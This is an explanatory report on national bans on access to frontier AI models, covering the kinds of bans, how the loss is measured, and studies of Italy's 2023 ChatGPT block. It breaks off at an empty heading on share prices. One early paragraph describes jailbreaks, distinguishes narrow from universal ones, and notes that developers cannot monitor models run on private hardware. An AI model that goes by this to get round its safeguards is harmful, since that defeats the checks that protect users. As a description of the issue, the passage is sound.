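# National bans on access to frontier AI models: harm to a country's own people and the feasibility of global enforcement

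## What is a frontier model, and in what ways can a country lose access to one?

A national ban on access to frontier AI is a government measure that keeps a group of people, usually everyone in a country or everyone outside it, from using one of the most capable AI systems. Some governments have aimed such bans at foreign products because they worried about where the data would go or what the system might tell people. In June 2026 the United States aimed one at an American product and its foreign users. Companies also turn away customers from particular countries without a government order, which looks much the same to someone trying to log in.

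### The models

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. "General-purpose" means that the same model can draft letters, write software and answer medical questions. The frontier moves as models improve, but a law that relies on the idea still needs a threshold. China's draft export rules of October 2026 use markers such as more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations in training, more than two trillion parameters, or abilities that rank among the world's top ten, according to Wallstreetcn's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, an explainer by an account with ties to China's state broadcaster. Of these, only the top-ten ranking adjusts as models improve. The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026 invites developers to show "covered models" to the government before release, but the threshold that makes a model "covered" is classified, according to *Gatekeeping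 the Frontier* by the British defence think tank RUSI.

The parameters in China's draft are the numbers that make up a trained model. Most people in the field call them weights. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without further help from the developer.

A hosted model stays on its provider's servers, and people use it over the internet through an app, a web page or a programming interface (an API) that takes requests from their own software. Users receive only the model's answers, so the provider can refuse a request, close an account or quickly shut off access for everyone. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run, so its developer can't cut off people who already have a copy. Many Chinese developers have released their models this way to win users, according to BOFIT's *Weekly Review 34/2026* (2026), from the Bank of Finland's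 institute for emerging economies. "Open" can mean many things, as Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* warns, and a company may publish the weights but keep the training data private, though only the weights matter for a ban.

A model can be both hosted and open. The Chinese company DeepSeek serves users from machines in China and also releases its models' weights for free, so a government that blocks the DeepSeek website does not stop residents from running copies on their own computers.

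Developers also try to stop their models from giving dangerous help, by training them to refuse and, with hosted models, by adding filters and monitoring. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get past these safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which get some forbidden information out of a model in specific circumstances, from universal ones, which unlock a wide range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic, an American company, suspects that no provider can at present resist every jailbreak. It tries instead to keep jailbreaks narrow or make them very expensive to find. It also monitors for those that succeed, which is why it keeps customer data from its Fable 5 model for 30 days. A developer can't do this monitoring when someone runs a model on private hardware.

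### Four ways to lose access

In an inbound ban, a state stops people on its own territory from using a model. China is the clearest example, having long blocked OpenAI's ChatGPT app, according to GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China*. Most of the harm from an inbound ban falls on the country's own residents and firms. The foreign company also loses a market, usually to domestic competitors. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that the absence of American chatbots spurred the growth of Chinese models from companies such as Alibaba and Baidu.

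The US government has also considered an inbound ban. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), the Commerce Department discussed in 2025 whether to put several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, which would in effect have cut off American access without a licence. The success of a new Chinese model, Kimi, revived the idea in July 2026. A ban would fairly clearly have hurt American companies, which had been adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheaper and, by then, about as good. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that no such listing had followed by mid-October.

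In an outbound ban, a state stops its own companies from supplying a model to foreigners. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. The government of the provider's country decides whether to impose such a ban. The ban harms the company and people abroad who have no vote in that country, though the June order harmed Americans as well.

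Outbound bans can withhold the use of a model or only the model itself. US export law has long treated giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". The June order went further and counted using a model over the internet as an export. Since 2009, the Commerce Department had advised that remote use of cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). China's October draft is close to that older American view. It covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access through APIs, websites and apps, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Under the draft, a user in Jakarta could still query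 a restricted model on a server in China, but the Chinese company would need permission to install the same model on a server in Jakarta.

A company can shut out a country on its own by geoblocking it, which means refusing to serve users who appear to be there. The best-known geoblock is OpenAI's. In July 2024, OpenAI cut off API users in places where it did not officially offer its services, including mainland China and Hong Kong (Chen, *Tech war*) and Cuba, Iran, Russia, North Korea, Syria and Venezuela (*OpenAI Blocks China and Elsewhere*). A provider does not have to explain such a decision, and OpenAI gave no specific reason. Users in the blocked country lose the service, and the provider loses the revenue from them.

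In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), Anthropic gave legal, regulatory and security risks as reasons for its regional restrictions. These risks include distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The same announcement said that Anthropic would also refuse to serve companies more than half owned by firms from an unsupported region, wherever those companies operate.

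China is therefore subject to both an inbound ban and a geoblock. Before July 2024 there was a gap between the two, and Chinese developers used the API to reach a product whose app their government had blocked. The overlap makes it harder to measure how much Beijing's ban harms people in China. If Beijing lifted the ban, OpenAI and Anthropic would still turn Chinese customers away, so the ban accounts for only part of the loss.

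A delayed or staged launch is a milder loss of access. The company releases its model later in some countries than in others, or to chosen partners before the public. American companies have held AI products back from the European Union while offering them elsewhere. RUSI notes that OpenAI used what it called a "staged release" for GPT-2 as early as 2019, and the German broadcaster DW reported that in June 2026 Fable 5 was open to the public while Mythos 5 went mostly to vetted organisations. When a model goes only to chosen partners, everyone else goes without it, at home as well as abroad, though often only for a while.

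A staged launch is formally the company's decision, but in practice the government can influence it. On 26 June 2026 another American developer released new models first to a small group of trusted partners, expecting a broader release within weeks. According to Mayer Brown, it did so at the government's request and told the government who the partners were. The government had not ordered it to do so. Outsiders cannot easily tell how free the company was to refuse, two weeks after the order to Anthropic, so it is hard to classify the case as a launch decision or an outbound ban. RUSI objects less to tiered access itself than to the lack of published criteria for the tiers and of any recourse for those denied access.

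### Bans on use, on building and on government devices

All of these measures restrict the use of models, not their development. A state can restrict development by forbidding its own laboratories to train a model or by denying another country's laboratories the means to do so. The United States is attempting the latter by restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China. These restrictions have not stopped Chinese development, but they have changed its direction. BOFIT reports that Chinese developers have concentrated on getting more out of each calculation. A ban on use leaves laboratories free to train models, so a country can bar its whole population from foreign models while its own companies race to build better ones.

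Using a model and building one are hard to separate, because access to an existing model can help people build new ones. The June order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees until a second letter on 26 June exempted them for Mythos 5. A company that cannot let some of its engineers use its best model will probably build the next one more slowly. A customer with permission to use a model can also collect its answers and train a competing model on them, which is called distillation. This is one reason a provider might care who owns its customers.

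Headlines about governments "banning DeepSeek" have often referred to bans on government devices, which are also easily mistaken for national bans. The most recent American example became public on 19 October 2026, when the Department of Homeland Security published a late-July order to federal civilian agencies. *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban* (Chan, 2026) reported that the agencies must remove DeepSeek's products, and other companies' products built on DeepSeek, from their systems and may not buy any more. The department's concerns included the location of DeepSeek's servers in China and the chance that the Chinese authorities could access sensitive American data. Everybody else in the United States may still use DeepSeek's models, mostly free of charge, and federal employees may use them at home.

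The concern about servers in China applies only to the hosted service, because an agency that ran the downloaded weights on its own machines would not send its questions there. The order still covers DeepSeek's products generally. The department may have had other reasons, since it wrote of "multiple threat vectors", but the case shows how easily a rule made with a hosted service in mind can also cover open weights.

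A device ban may also affect the choices of software firms and cloud providers outside government, according to The Star's *Washington’s DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (2026). A likely reason is that a software company with one federal customer cannot sell that customer anything built on DeepSeek, and it may not think a second version for everyone else worth the trouble. But this pressure is only commercial, and a firm that wants the model can still use it. We can therefore learn little about a ban on a whole population from evidence of whether device bans cause harm.

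### Harm and enforcement

Any ban of the larger kind raises the questions of whether it harms the people of the country that imposes it, and whether anyone can enforce rules about who may use which model when the users, the provider and the computers are in different countries.

A ban usually leaves people with some access to AI, so their loss is the capability gap, the difference between the best model that exists and the best one they may use. Customers who lost Fable 5 on 12 June kept all of Anthropic's older models, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Chinese users have had no official access to ChatGPT for years, but they can use domestic models. A conclusion about harm in one of these cases may not hold for the other.

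A ban that is easy to evade does less harm and less good than its text suggests, because it affects only the people it actually stops. RTÉ reported that some users in China reach ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude through a VPN, a service that disguises their location by routing their traffic through another country. The ban does not harm these users, but it also does not achieve whatever purpose it had in stopping them.

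Evasion need not reduce a ban's harms and benefits equally, however. It takes some effort, and the people most willing to make that effort may be the ones the government meant to stop. Someone who wants help with a job application gives up at the first error message, while a hacking group with a budget keeps trying. A ban that people can evade could therefore still do most of its harm while losing most of its benefit. How easily they can evade it depends heavily on the kind of model, because a hosted model has a provider who can at least check who is asking, and a downloaded copy of an open-weight model does not.

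## How would a ban harm the people it applies to, and how is the loss measured?

The claim that a ban harms the people under it rests on four premises:

1. The best model is worth more to them than the models they may still use.
2. They would use it if they could.
3. People elsewhere keep it.
4. The difference matters for their income, health, learning or security.

Any of these premises can turn out to be false. A country loses little if it has an equally good model of its own, or if its people would not have used the foreign one. If every country imposed the same ban, nobody abroad would gain an advantage, but everyone would still lose the use of the model. The premises fit hosted models best, since a ban on an open-weight model mainly hurts the organisations that obey it.

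### A formula for the loss

As arithmetic, the argument looks like this:

*Net loss = users × (value of best model − value of best permitted model) × share who comply × time + cost of workarounds − harm avoided*

"Users" are the people who would use the best model, who may be far fewer than all AI users. "Value" is what a month of use is worth to one of them, minus the price they pay. "Harm avoided" is the harm the ban prevents, such as leaks of people's data. Estimating it requires separate evidence, so the example below sets it at zero.

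The numbers in the example are invented. Ten million people would use the best model, which is worth $60 a month to each of them. Three in ten evade the ban, at a cost of $5 a month each. The table compares a country where the best permitted model is worth $50 a month with one that has no permitted model.

| | Close substitute | No substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly loss per person who complies | $10 | $60 |
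| Loss to the 7 million who comply | $70 million | $420 million |
| Workaround costs of the 3 million who evade | $15 million | $15 million |
| Total per month | $85 million | $435 million |

The larger total is probably too high even on its own assumptions. With $60 a month at stake instead of $10, more people would evade the ban, and nobody who can do so for $5 needs to lose more than $5.

Using the average gap of $10 can also misstate the total loss. Suppose the 3 million evaders are the people who need the model most, with a gap of $24 each, and the other 7 million have a gap of only $4. The average is still $10, but the total loss drops from $85 million to $43 million. If instead the people with the most at stake work for hospitals and banks that forbid workarounds, the total loss is higher than $85 million.

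### What the best model is worth

Surveys give a rough idea of how much users would lose. For *What is Generative AI Worth?* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues asked about 2,000 American users in March 2026 whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in return for a payment, chosen at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. From the refusals at each amount, they estimated that the average user would want $124.50 and the median user only about $11. Twelve per cent refused even $500, and they account for roughly half of the average when their valuations are capped at $500.

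Half of American users valued all AI tools together at about $11 a month or less, so having the best model instead of the next best can be worth at most that much to them. These values come from hypothetical offers, though, and people may misjudge what they would accept.

Economists call the sum that people demand for giving something up their "willingness to accept". Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* explains that this sum is already net of the price, because someone who gives up a paid service also stops paying for it. Asking what people would pay produces much smaller numbers. The consultancy Recon Analytics (2026) found that Americans who use the free version of ChatGPT several times a day would pay $11.80 a month on average, and casual users $4.92. Part of the difference comes from the sample, which leaves out everyone who already pays, but people also tend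 to demand more for a thing they have than they would pay to get it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues consider willingness to accept the right measure for things people already possess, which suits a ban that takes a working model away. For a model that never launched in a country, willingness to pay seems the more natural measure, and it would make the same loss look several times smaller.

None of these surveys measured the gap, because respondents were giving up every AI tool at once. Those who used several tools did not value AI significantly more than those who used one. Brynjolfsson and colleagues see this as a possible hint that the average user can easily swap one tool for another.

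Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, comes closer to measuring the gap. The data are about 85,000 votes from LMArena, a website where people type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and choose the better one. Caoui used them to estimate how much more value users got from the models on the market in July 2025 than from those of July 2024. The gain was 38% if people pick the best model for each question and 54% if they stay with one company. Caoui then applied these percentages to a survey estimate that AI was worth $98 a month to the average American user, which gives $37 to $53 a month. Users would lose about that much if a ban set their whole country back by a year. In the invented example, a gap of this size would raise the total loss from $85 million a month to between $277 million and $385 million.

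The dollar figures are shaky, however. They depend on the assumption that a percentage on a statistical scale of satisfaction carries over directly to money, and they include a gain simply from having more models to choose from. About 40% of the improvement came from qualities such as tone, formatting and readability, which developers of permitted models could presumably copy more easily than better reasoning.

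The loss can be measured in working time, which is easier to quantify than satisfaction. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers tasks from their own professions and randomly assigned each person one of thirteen models or none. Each year of progress in the models cut the time for a task by about 8%. Someone with a year-old model would therefore need nearly 9% longer than someone with the newest one, or about two extra minutes on a 25-minute task. Access to a model raised base earnings per minute by 81% compared with having none. Losing a year of progress would have hurt these professionals far less than losing AI altogether.

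Expert graders marked the work out of seven. On analytical and writing tasks, the best models scored above six without human help. People working with a model averaged about 4.3 whether the model was weak or strong, because they improved the weak models' drafts and made the strong models' drafts worse.

The 8% may overstate the gap between one year's models and the next. Merali placed the people without AI at month zero on the timeline, so part of the trend may reflect the effect of having a model at all. The figure may also be too low for the models of late 2026, because participants worked in a plain chat window with few tools, while current models can work through long jobs largely on their own.

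The newest models seem to be worth their price on those long jobs. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, found Anthropic's Fable 5.2 not appreciably better than its Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes, and recommended it for tasks that are difficult, complex or long. The analysts Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, also think Fable 5.2 is not worth paying for on many tasks. Their benchmark focuses on the fields where they expect the best models to matter most, including chip design, cybersecurity, biology, finance and law. Governments worry about misuse in some of the same fields, so a ban aimed at a model's dangerous abilities may well take away its most valuable ones too.

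The assumption that people would use the best model holds for only some of them. In a survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, about a quarter of users had access to a paid subscription. If a company offers its best model only to paying customers, other users lose nothing from a ban on that model until the same abilities reach the free version, and a short ban may end before then.

### Who loses most

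Frequent users would lose the most from a ban. Their median valuation in the Brynjolfsson survey was about $37 a month higher than that of infrequent users, and using AI for work added about $9. Neither a college degree nor living in the countryside made a significant difference.

Relative to their size, small firms probably lose more than large ones because they have fewer ways around a ban. A multinational can move some of the work to an office abroad and pay lawyers to check that this is legal, while a four-person software company will more likely settle for the permitted models.

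Novices suffer most when a ban leaves them with no substitute, since they may lack the skill to do the work themselves. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, asked ten frequent users in South Korea, six of them students, to keep a diary while going without any language model for four working days. One student had never done a coding assignment without ChatGPT and doubted it was possible. Others postponed work until the study was over or accepted a lower standard. A private English teacher took so much longer to find materials that the work ran into overtime. But the participants also understood their work better and felt that it was more their own, and all ten thought that using language models had held back their skills. A ban might therefore help people learn, at least those who would otherwise have let the model do the exercise. A four-day study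 of ten people can't settle the matter, and a ban that left them an older model would have been much milder.

Researchers depend on models they do not control. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, examined 74,029 papers on natural language processing and found that nearly half of those published since 2023 used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. A researcher who cannot use these models cannot repeat those experiments. Work that does not need the newest model may also suffer, because reviewers can come to expect its use. However, more than half of the papers since 2023 used open-weight models, so much of the field's research could continue under a ban on hosted models.

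An outbound ban can also shut out a laboratory's own foreign staff, as the June order did at Anthropic. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) says that up to 70% of technical staff at leading American laboratories are foreign-born, and concludes that a ban on foreign nationals locks most of the engineers out of their own models. That conclusion is too strong, since many foreign-born people are US citizens, but even if far fewer staff are foreign nationals, they would include people whom a laboratory could not quickly replace.

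### Falling behind

The losses described so far are absolute, meaning that people are worse off than they would have been with the better model. They may also fall behind competitors who still have it. One participant in the Korean diary study once thought using language models was cheating, but came to believe that "you're the only one losing out if you don't". That participant's colleagues still had ChatGPT. A national ban would have taken it from them too, so the participant would not have fallen behind them by going without it.

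Loss of position therefore falls mainly on people who compete with foreigners. A hairdresser in the banned country won't lose customers to a salon abroad, but a freelance translator who needs 60 minutes for a job that takes a foreign rival 55 may lose the contract, and with it much more than five minutes' pay. The rival gains what the translator loses, so the two would largely cancel out in an estimate of the harm to the whole world, while an estimate for one country would count only the translator's loss. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that national success will depend more on how widely and safely AI spreads through industry than on which laboratory is first. If so, a country that uses slightly older models widely could do better than a rival that has the best model but hardly uses it.

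Multiplying a monthly loss by the length of the ban assumes that each month does equal harm, so it can understate the harm of a long ban. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think that people might want more than twelve times as much money to go without AI for a year as for a month. Some losses, such as a report taking an extra day, stop when access returns. Others grow, because a person who did not learn a skill this year cannot build on it next year.

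Whether the productivity gap also grows depends on how fast the permitted models improve. If a ban froze a country's models at one date while frontier models kept cutting task times by 8% a year, as Merali estimates, its workers would take about 9% longer than foreign workers to do the same tasks after one year and about 50% longer after five. If the permitted models improved just as fast but stayed a year behind, the difference would remain at about 9%. Slower research could widen the gap further, since each result helps to produce the next. Dong and colleagues cite a finding that authors who use language models publish over 30% more, though more papers do not necessarily mean more knowledge, and these authors may have been more productive to begin with.

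### The objection from slow adoption

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the pace at which AI transforms society depends more on human and organisational change than on progress in capabilities. Two of them had made the case for slow diffusion in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* in 2025. They were not writing about bans, but if they are right, the difference between the best model and a slightly older one matters less than it appears to. AI may well speed up drug discovery, for instance, but patients still have to wait years for clinical trials. A country that lost the best model for three months would probably have just as many new medicines a decade later.

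Some of the evidence on users points the same way. In Merali's experiment, people's editing kept the stronger models from producing better work. Stanford Digital Economy Lab found that the value of AI to the average American user fell slightly between March and July 2026, although the total rose to $183 billion a year because more people were using it. The average may have fallen because new users value AI less than earlier users do, but these figures show no sign that each new generation of models makes a large difference to the typical person.

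A small improvement in a model can make a large difference to a particular task. The research organisation Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, and *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two leading models met 65% of the standards that a human employee would have to meet. A person still has to check and repair work at that level, so it saves some time but replaces nobody. When a model meets the whole standard for a task, the organisation can hand the task over. This had already happened with simple charts, which Fable 5.1 usually got right at the first attempt. An organisation restricted to a model just below that level would have to keep paying someone to fix its charts. Few tasks at Epoch had reached that point by November, when *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee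 standard.

Slow adoption can also make a long ban worse. If a company needs two years to reorganise its work around a new kind of model, a ban delays the start of those two years. Staff can practise on the permitted models in the meantime, and much of what they learn will carry over, unless the banned model does something the permitted ones cannot do at all. Kapoor and colleagues treat the obstacles as things to remove, and ask how drug testing could become faster. The more of these obstacles a country removes, the more it would lose by going without the best model.

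## What did Italy's 2023 block on ChatGPT do to Italian workers and firms?

For four weeks in the spring of 2023, people in Italy could not officially use ChatGPT, while people in France, Spain and Austria could. Economists have used this difference to measure what workers do when they lose access to a model, which surveys about hypothetical payments cannot show. The block was an inbound ban on a hosted model, and the research mainly covers software developers and financial analysts. Developers as a group produced either slightly less or about the same, and analysts in Italy published fewer forecasts. The studies contradict each other on whether the block hurt or helped beginners.

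### How the block began and ended

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI later confirmed that the bug could also have exposed names, email addresses and the last four digits of credit cards. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened an investigation, and on 30 March its president issued an urgent order on privacy grounds, according to the Garante's later decision in the case, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024).

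*The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) describes the order as a temporary stop to the processing of personal data from people in Italy through ChatGPT. The order did not tell OpenAI to block anyone, but a chatbot can hardly answer people without processing their accounts and what they type. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review* (2023). OpenAI suspended the service overnight, as L'Unione Sarda's *ChatGpt is unreachable* reported. It refused connections from Italian IP addresses, the numbers that roughly show where a device is connected. The inbound ban took effect through this geoblock, and the legal duty fell on OpenAI, not on its users.

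Deputy Prime Minister Matteo Salvini objected to the block, saying that young people, companies and start-ups were using ChatGPT for work and that Italy would fall behind the rest of Europe without it.

Talks began within days. In its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), the Garante set nine conditions and promised to suspend its order once OpenAI had met the first seven, due by 30 April. They included a notice about the use of personal data in training, a way to object to that use, and an age question at the first login. On 28 April OpenAI wrote that it had complied, and the service returned the same day. ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023) reported that the company had also made some of the new information available outside Europe. The investigation continued and led to a €15 million fine, which a Rome court annulled in March 2026 on a procedural point, according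 to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026).

The conditions for lifting the block mostly concerned notices, forms and age checks, so Italians got back much the same chatbot they had lost. Researchers can therefore compare the weeks before, during and after the block without having to allow for a new model.

### How researchers isolate the effect

Italian output could have fallen in April 2023 for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT, such as the Easter holiday on 9 April. The studies therefore use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in Italy with the change over the same period in countries without a block.

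Suppose, with invented numbers, that developer activity rose 3% in Italy that April and 10% in France. If Italian activity would otherwise have grown as fast as French activity, it would have reached 110 for every 100 before the block, so the actual 103 was 6.4% lower. Someone who looked only at Italy would miss this loss because activity there still rose.

The calculation assumes that the two countries would have moved together without the block, which economists call parallel trends. Nobody can observe what Italians would have done in April with ChatGPT, but researchers can check whether the countries moved together beforehand. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, found no significant divergence among developers in the eight weeks before the block. The way the block happened also supports the assumption. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) note in *Capital Market Consequences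 of Generative AI* that it came without warning and for legal reasons, so its timing was unrelated to how Italian companies were doing.

The result is an average over everyone in the Italian sample, including people who had never used ChatGPT and people who kept using it through a VPN. Any loss among those who lost access should therefore be larger. If 40% of developers had used ChatGPT and a quarter of those evaded the block, 30% would have lost access. An average loss of 6.4% across the sample would then mean a loss of about 21% for each of them. These shares are also invented, because the developer studies could not observe who was using ChatGPT.

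### Software developers

The developer studies all use data from GitHub, a website where programmers store and collaborate on code. GitHub records the time of each public action. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) released their first results in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* on 20 April, while the block was still in force. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) replaced these with a new analysis of a larger sample. Bonabi and colleagues followed a still larger sample for four months.

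| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, first version | Kreitmeir and Raschky, second version | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Over 8,000 | Over 36,000 | 88,022 |
| Comparison countries | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Period | 27–28 March against 3–4 April | 27–30 March against 3–6 April | Eight weeks before, four during, four after |
| Main measure | Whether a developer published a release that day | Whether a developer did any productive work that day | Number of projects started, code changes saved and changes proposed each week |
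| Main result | Down about 50% for two working days, among developers with a listed employer | No significant change overall, up among the less experienced | Down 6.4% during the block |

The 50% drop in the first version refers to releases, which are finished versions of a program that other people can download, though the abstract describes it as a collapse in output. On an average day, only 2.4% of the developers with a listed employer published a release. The block lowered that share by 1.2 percentage points, but the margin of error for the drop runs from about a tenth of the usual rate to about nine tenths. The same developers' total activity on GitHub and their code contributions did not change significantly. Developers without a listed employer showed no significant change on any measure. The drop in releases was no longer detectable on the next three working days in the analysis.

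Kreitmeir and Raschky suspected that developers had spent the lost time finding ways around the block, since use of VPNs and Tor, a network that hides a user's location, rose in the same days. Whatever the reason, releasing a program two days late does not halve a team's output.

In the second version, the overall effect disappeared. The share of developers who did any productive work on a given day rose by an estimated 3% relative to the comparison countries, with a margin of error from a fall of about 4% to a rise of about 9%. One measure did get worse, as Italian developers became about a third less likely to close an issue, which means marking a bug report or request as dealt with. Kreitmeir and Raschky see closing issues as more routine work, in which a chatbot might well save time.

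Surprisingly, the less experienced half of the sample (people who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later) was about 10% more likely than expected to produce something on the first two working days of the block. Project owners also accepted more of the changes these users proposed. Kreitmeir and Raschky think ChatGPT had been misleading them. They cite a test in which 52% of its answers to 517 programming questions were wrong and readers overlooked the errors 39% of the time. Experienced programmers would presumably notice more of these errors, or notice them sooner. Kreitmeir and Raschky acknowledge that ChatGPT might simply have been a distraction. The improvement shrank over the following days, perhaps because people regained access to ChatGPT.

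Kreitmeir and Raschky checked whether the pattern was typical of the week before Easter in Italy by repeating the analysis for the same week of 2022, when there was no block. They found no similar pattern in that week or in the week before the 2023 block, which they also tested.

Bonabi and colleagues found that Italian developers were 6.4% less productive during the block than expected from the comparison group, and that their productivity returned to normal afterwards. The developers had averaged about six of the counted actions a week, so the loss was roughly one action every two and a half weeks. Almost all of these actions are "commits", which are saved changes to code that can range from a corrected typo to a week's work.

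Novices accounted for most of the loss. Bonabi and colleagues defined novices as the quarter of developers who had joined GitHub most recently. Novices' productivity fell by 15.2% and had not fully recovered after four weeks of restored access. More experienced developers showed no significant change. This agrees with the common view that beginners rely most on AI, but it directly contradicts Kreitmeir and Raschky's findings.

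The data cover only public projects. In the weeks before the block, the Italian developers averaged more contributions to private projects than commits (saved changes) to public ones, and some of the private work was presumably for employers. The studies would overstate the economic loss if developers gave up hobby projects to keep up at work, and would miss most of it if the loss was worse at work.

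### Skills and cooperation

Bonabi and colleagues also counted how many programming languages each developer used for the first time. This number fell by 8.4% during the block, but a fall that large could occur by chance somewhat more than one time in twenty even if the block had no effect. Among moderately experienced developers, the fall was larger, at 15.2%, and the statistical evidence for it was stronger. Within that group, the researchers report drops of 50% for languages used in operating systems and similar software, and 64.5% for specialised languages such as those for blockchain contracts. They warn against taking these sizes literally, because few people pick up such a language in any given month. It is also unclear how much anyone forgot or failed to learn, because using a language for the first time with a chatbot's help may involve little learning, and some developers may have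 postponed it by only three weeks.

Bonabi and colleagues measured knowledge sharing by counting bug reports, discussions and reviews of other people's code. It did not fall significantly during the block, although it should have if ChatGPT helps people take part in these activities. After the chatbot came back, it rose to 9.6% above its earlier level. They suggest that ChatGPT freed up time which developers then spent helping each other, but the developers had had the same chatbot before the block without reaching that level. Most of the evidence also comes from a single week in May, when the figure was 21% above the baseline, and something else may have happened in Italy that week. The abstract's claim that access to ChatGPT raises knowledge sharing by 9.6% is therefore stronger than the evidence supports.

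### Why the developer studies disagree

Bonabi and colleagues explain the disagreement by arguing that software takes weeks to design, write and test, so a comparison of a few days may miss the harm. Their own results weaken this explanation, because the loss did not grow during the block. They found a drop of 8.7% in the first week, which is larger than the drop for the whole period. That week contains all the days in Kreitmeir and Raschky's analysis, so the two teams looked at nearly the same days on the same website and got different answers.

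The loss also varied from week to week. Productivity was 7.9%, 2.9%, 0.7% and 7.4% below the level expected from the comparison countries in successive weeks, and the two middle figures are indistinguishable from zero. The fourth week included Italy's Liberation Day holiday on Tuesday 25 April, so many Italians probably took the Monday off too. Bonabi and colleagues adjusted for official holidays, but that adjustment would not capture the extra days off.

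The studies may disagree partly because they measured output differently. Kreitmeir and Raschky recorded only whether a developer had done something on a given day, so their measure would miss a drop from ten saved changes to two. Bonabi and colleagues counted every change. But Kreitmeir and Raschky reached broadly the same results when they repeated their analysis with counts, so this cannot be the whole explanation either. Their results also changed little when they left out each comparison country in turn.

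The teams also drew the line between beginners and experts in different places. Someone who joined GitHub in 2018 is less experienced by Kreitmeir and Raschky's definition but may well fall into Bonabi and colleagues' middle group. Both definitions rely on the age of the account, so a programmer with 20 years' experience who signed up in 2022 counts as a beginner. Chatbots could hurt people with four years' experience and help those with one, but one would expect the opposite if the harm comes from difficulty spotting errors.

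People who got around the block shrink any average loss or gain. Evasion can therefore explain why the measured effects are small, but not why they go in opposite directions. The number of people evading the block probably grew over time, which would fit the recovery in the second and third weeks but not the drop in the fourth.

Researchers disagree about which other chatbots Italians could use during the block. Kreitmeir and Raschky state that Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude remained accessible. Bonabi and colleagues date their European launches to July 2023 and May 2024, and Bertomeu and colleagues give the same month for Bard, so Italians probably had neither during the block. GitHub Copilot, a paid tool that completes lines of code, remained available. Productivity fell by 5.2% in projects written in languages that Copilot fully supported and by 8.5% in projects written in other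 languages. This would be expected if Copilot replaced some of what ChatGPT had done, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

Developers as a whole seem unlikely to have lost more than a tenth, and they may have lost nothing. It is unclear from the evidence whether the block helped or hurt beginners.

### Financial analysts

The evidence on analysts is more consistent. Bertomeu and colleagues studied 177 analysts who forecast earnings for 112 Italian companies. About a third of them worked in Italy, judging by their office phone numbers, and the others worked abroad, where ChatGPT was still available. The researchers compared analysts who covered the same company, so bad news about that company should have affected both groups alike.

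During the block, the chance that the analysts in Italy would issue any forecast for a company in a given month fell by 10.9% relative to that of their foreign colleagues. They also issued fewer forecasts each. The working paper could not show whether they had been using ChatGPT to digest company reports or to write up their conclusions.

Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2025) add evidence on this link in the journal version of their paper, *The impact of generative AI on information processing*. They ran the analysts' reports through AI-text detectors and found that analysts in Italy used less AI during the block. The effects were stronger among analysts whose earlier reports had looked more AI-written. These detectors often misjudge a single document, but they can still be informative about averages across many. The analysts' forecasts also became less accurate, which makes it harder to argue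 that the block merely stopped them from publishing filler.

The block may have affected analysts more clearly than programmers because analysts had fewer ways around it. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that many companies do not let employees install a VPN on the office network, while many programmers who contribute to public projects work for themselves or for small firms. A bank employee may have had no choice but to comply.

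Investors also seem to have struggled during the block. The gap between the buying and selling prices of Italian shares widened. Traders usually demand a wider gap when they worry that someone else knows more than they do. The gap widened less for companies with many foreign shareholders, who still had ChatGPT.

### Share prices

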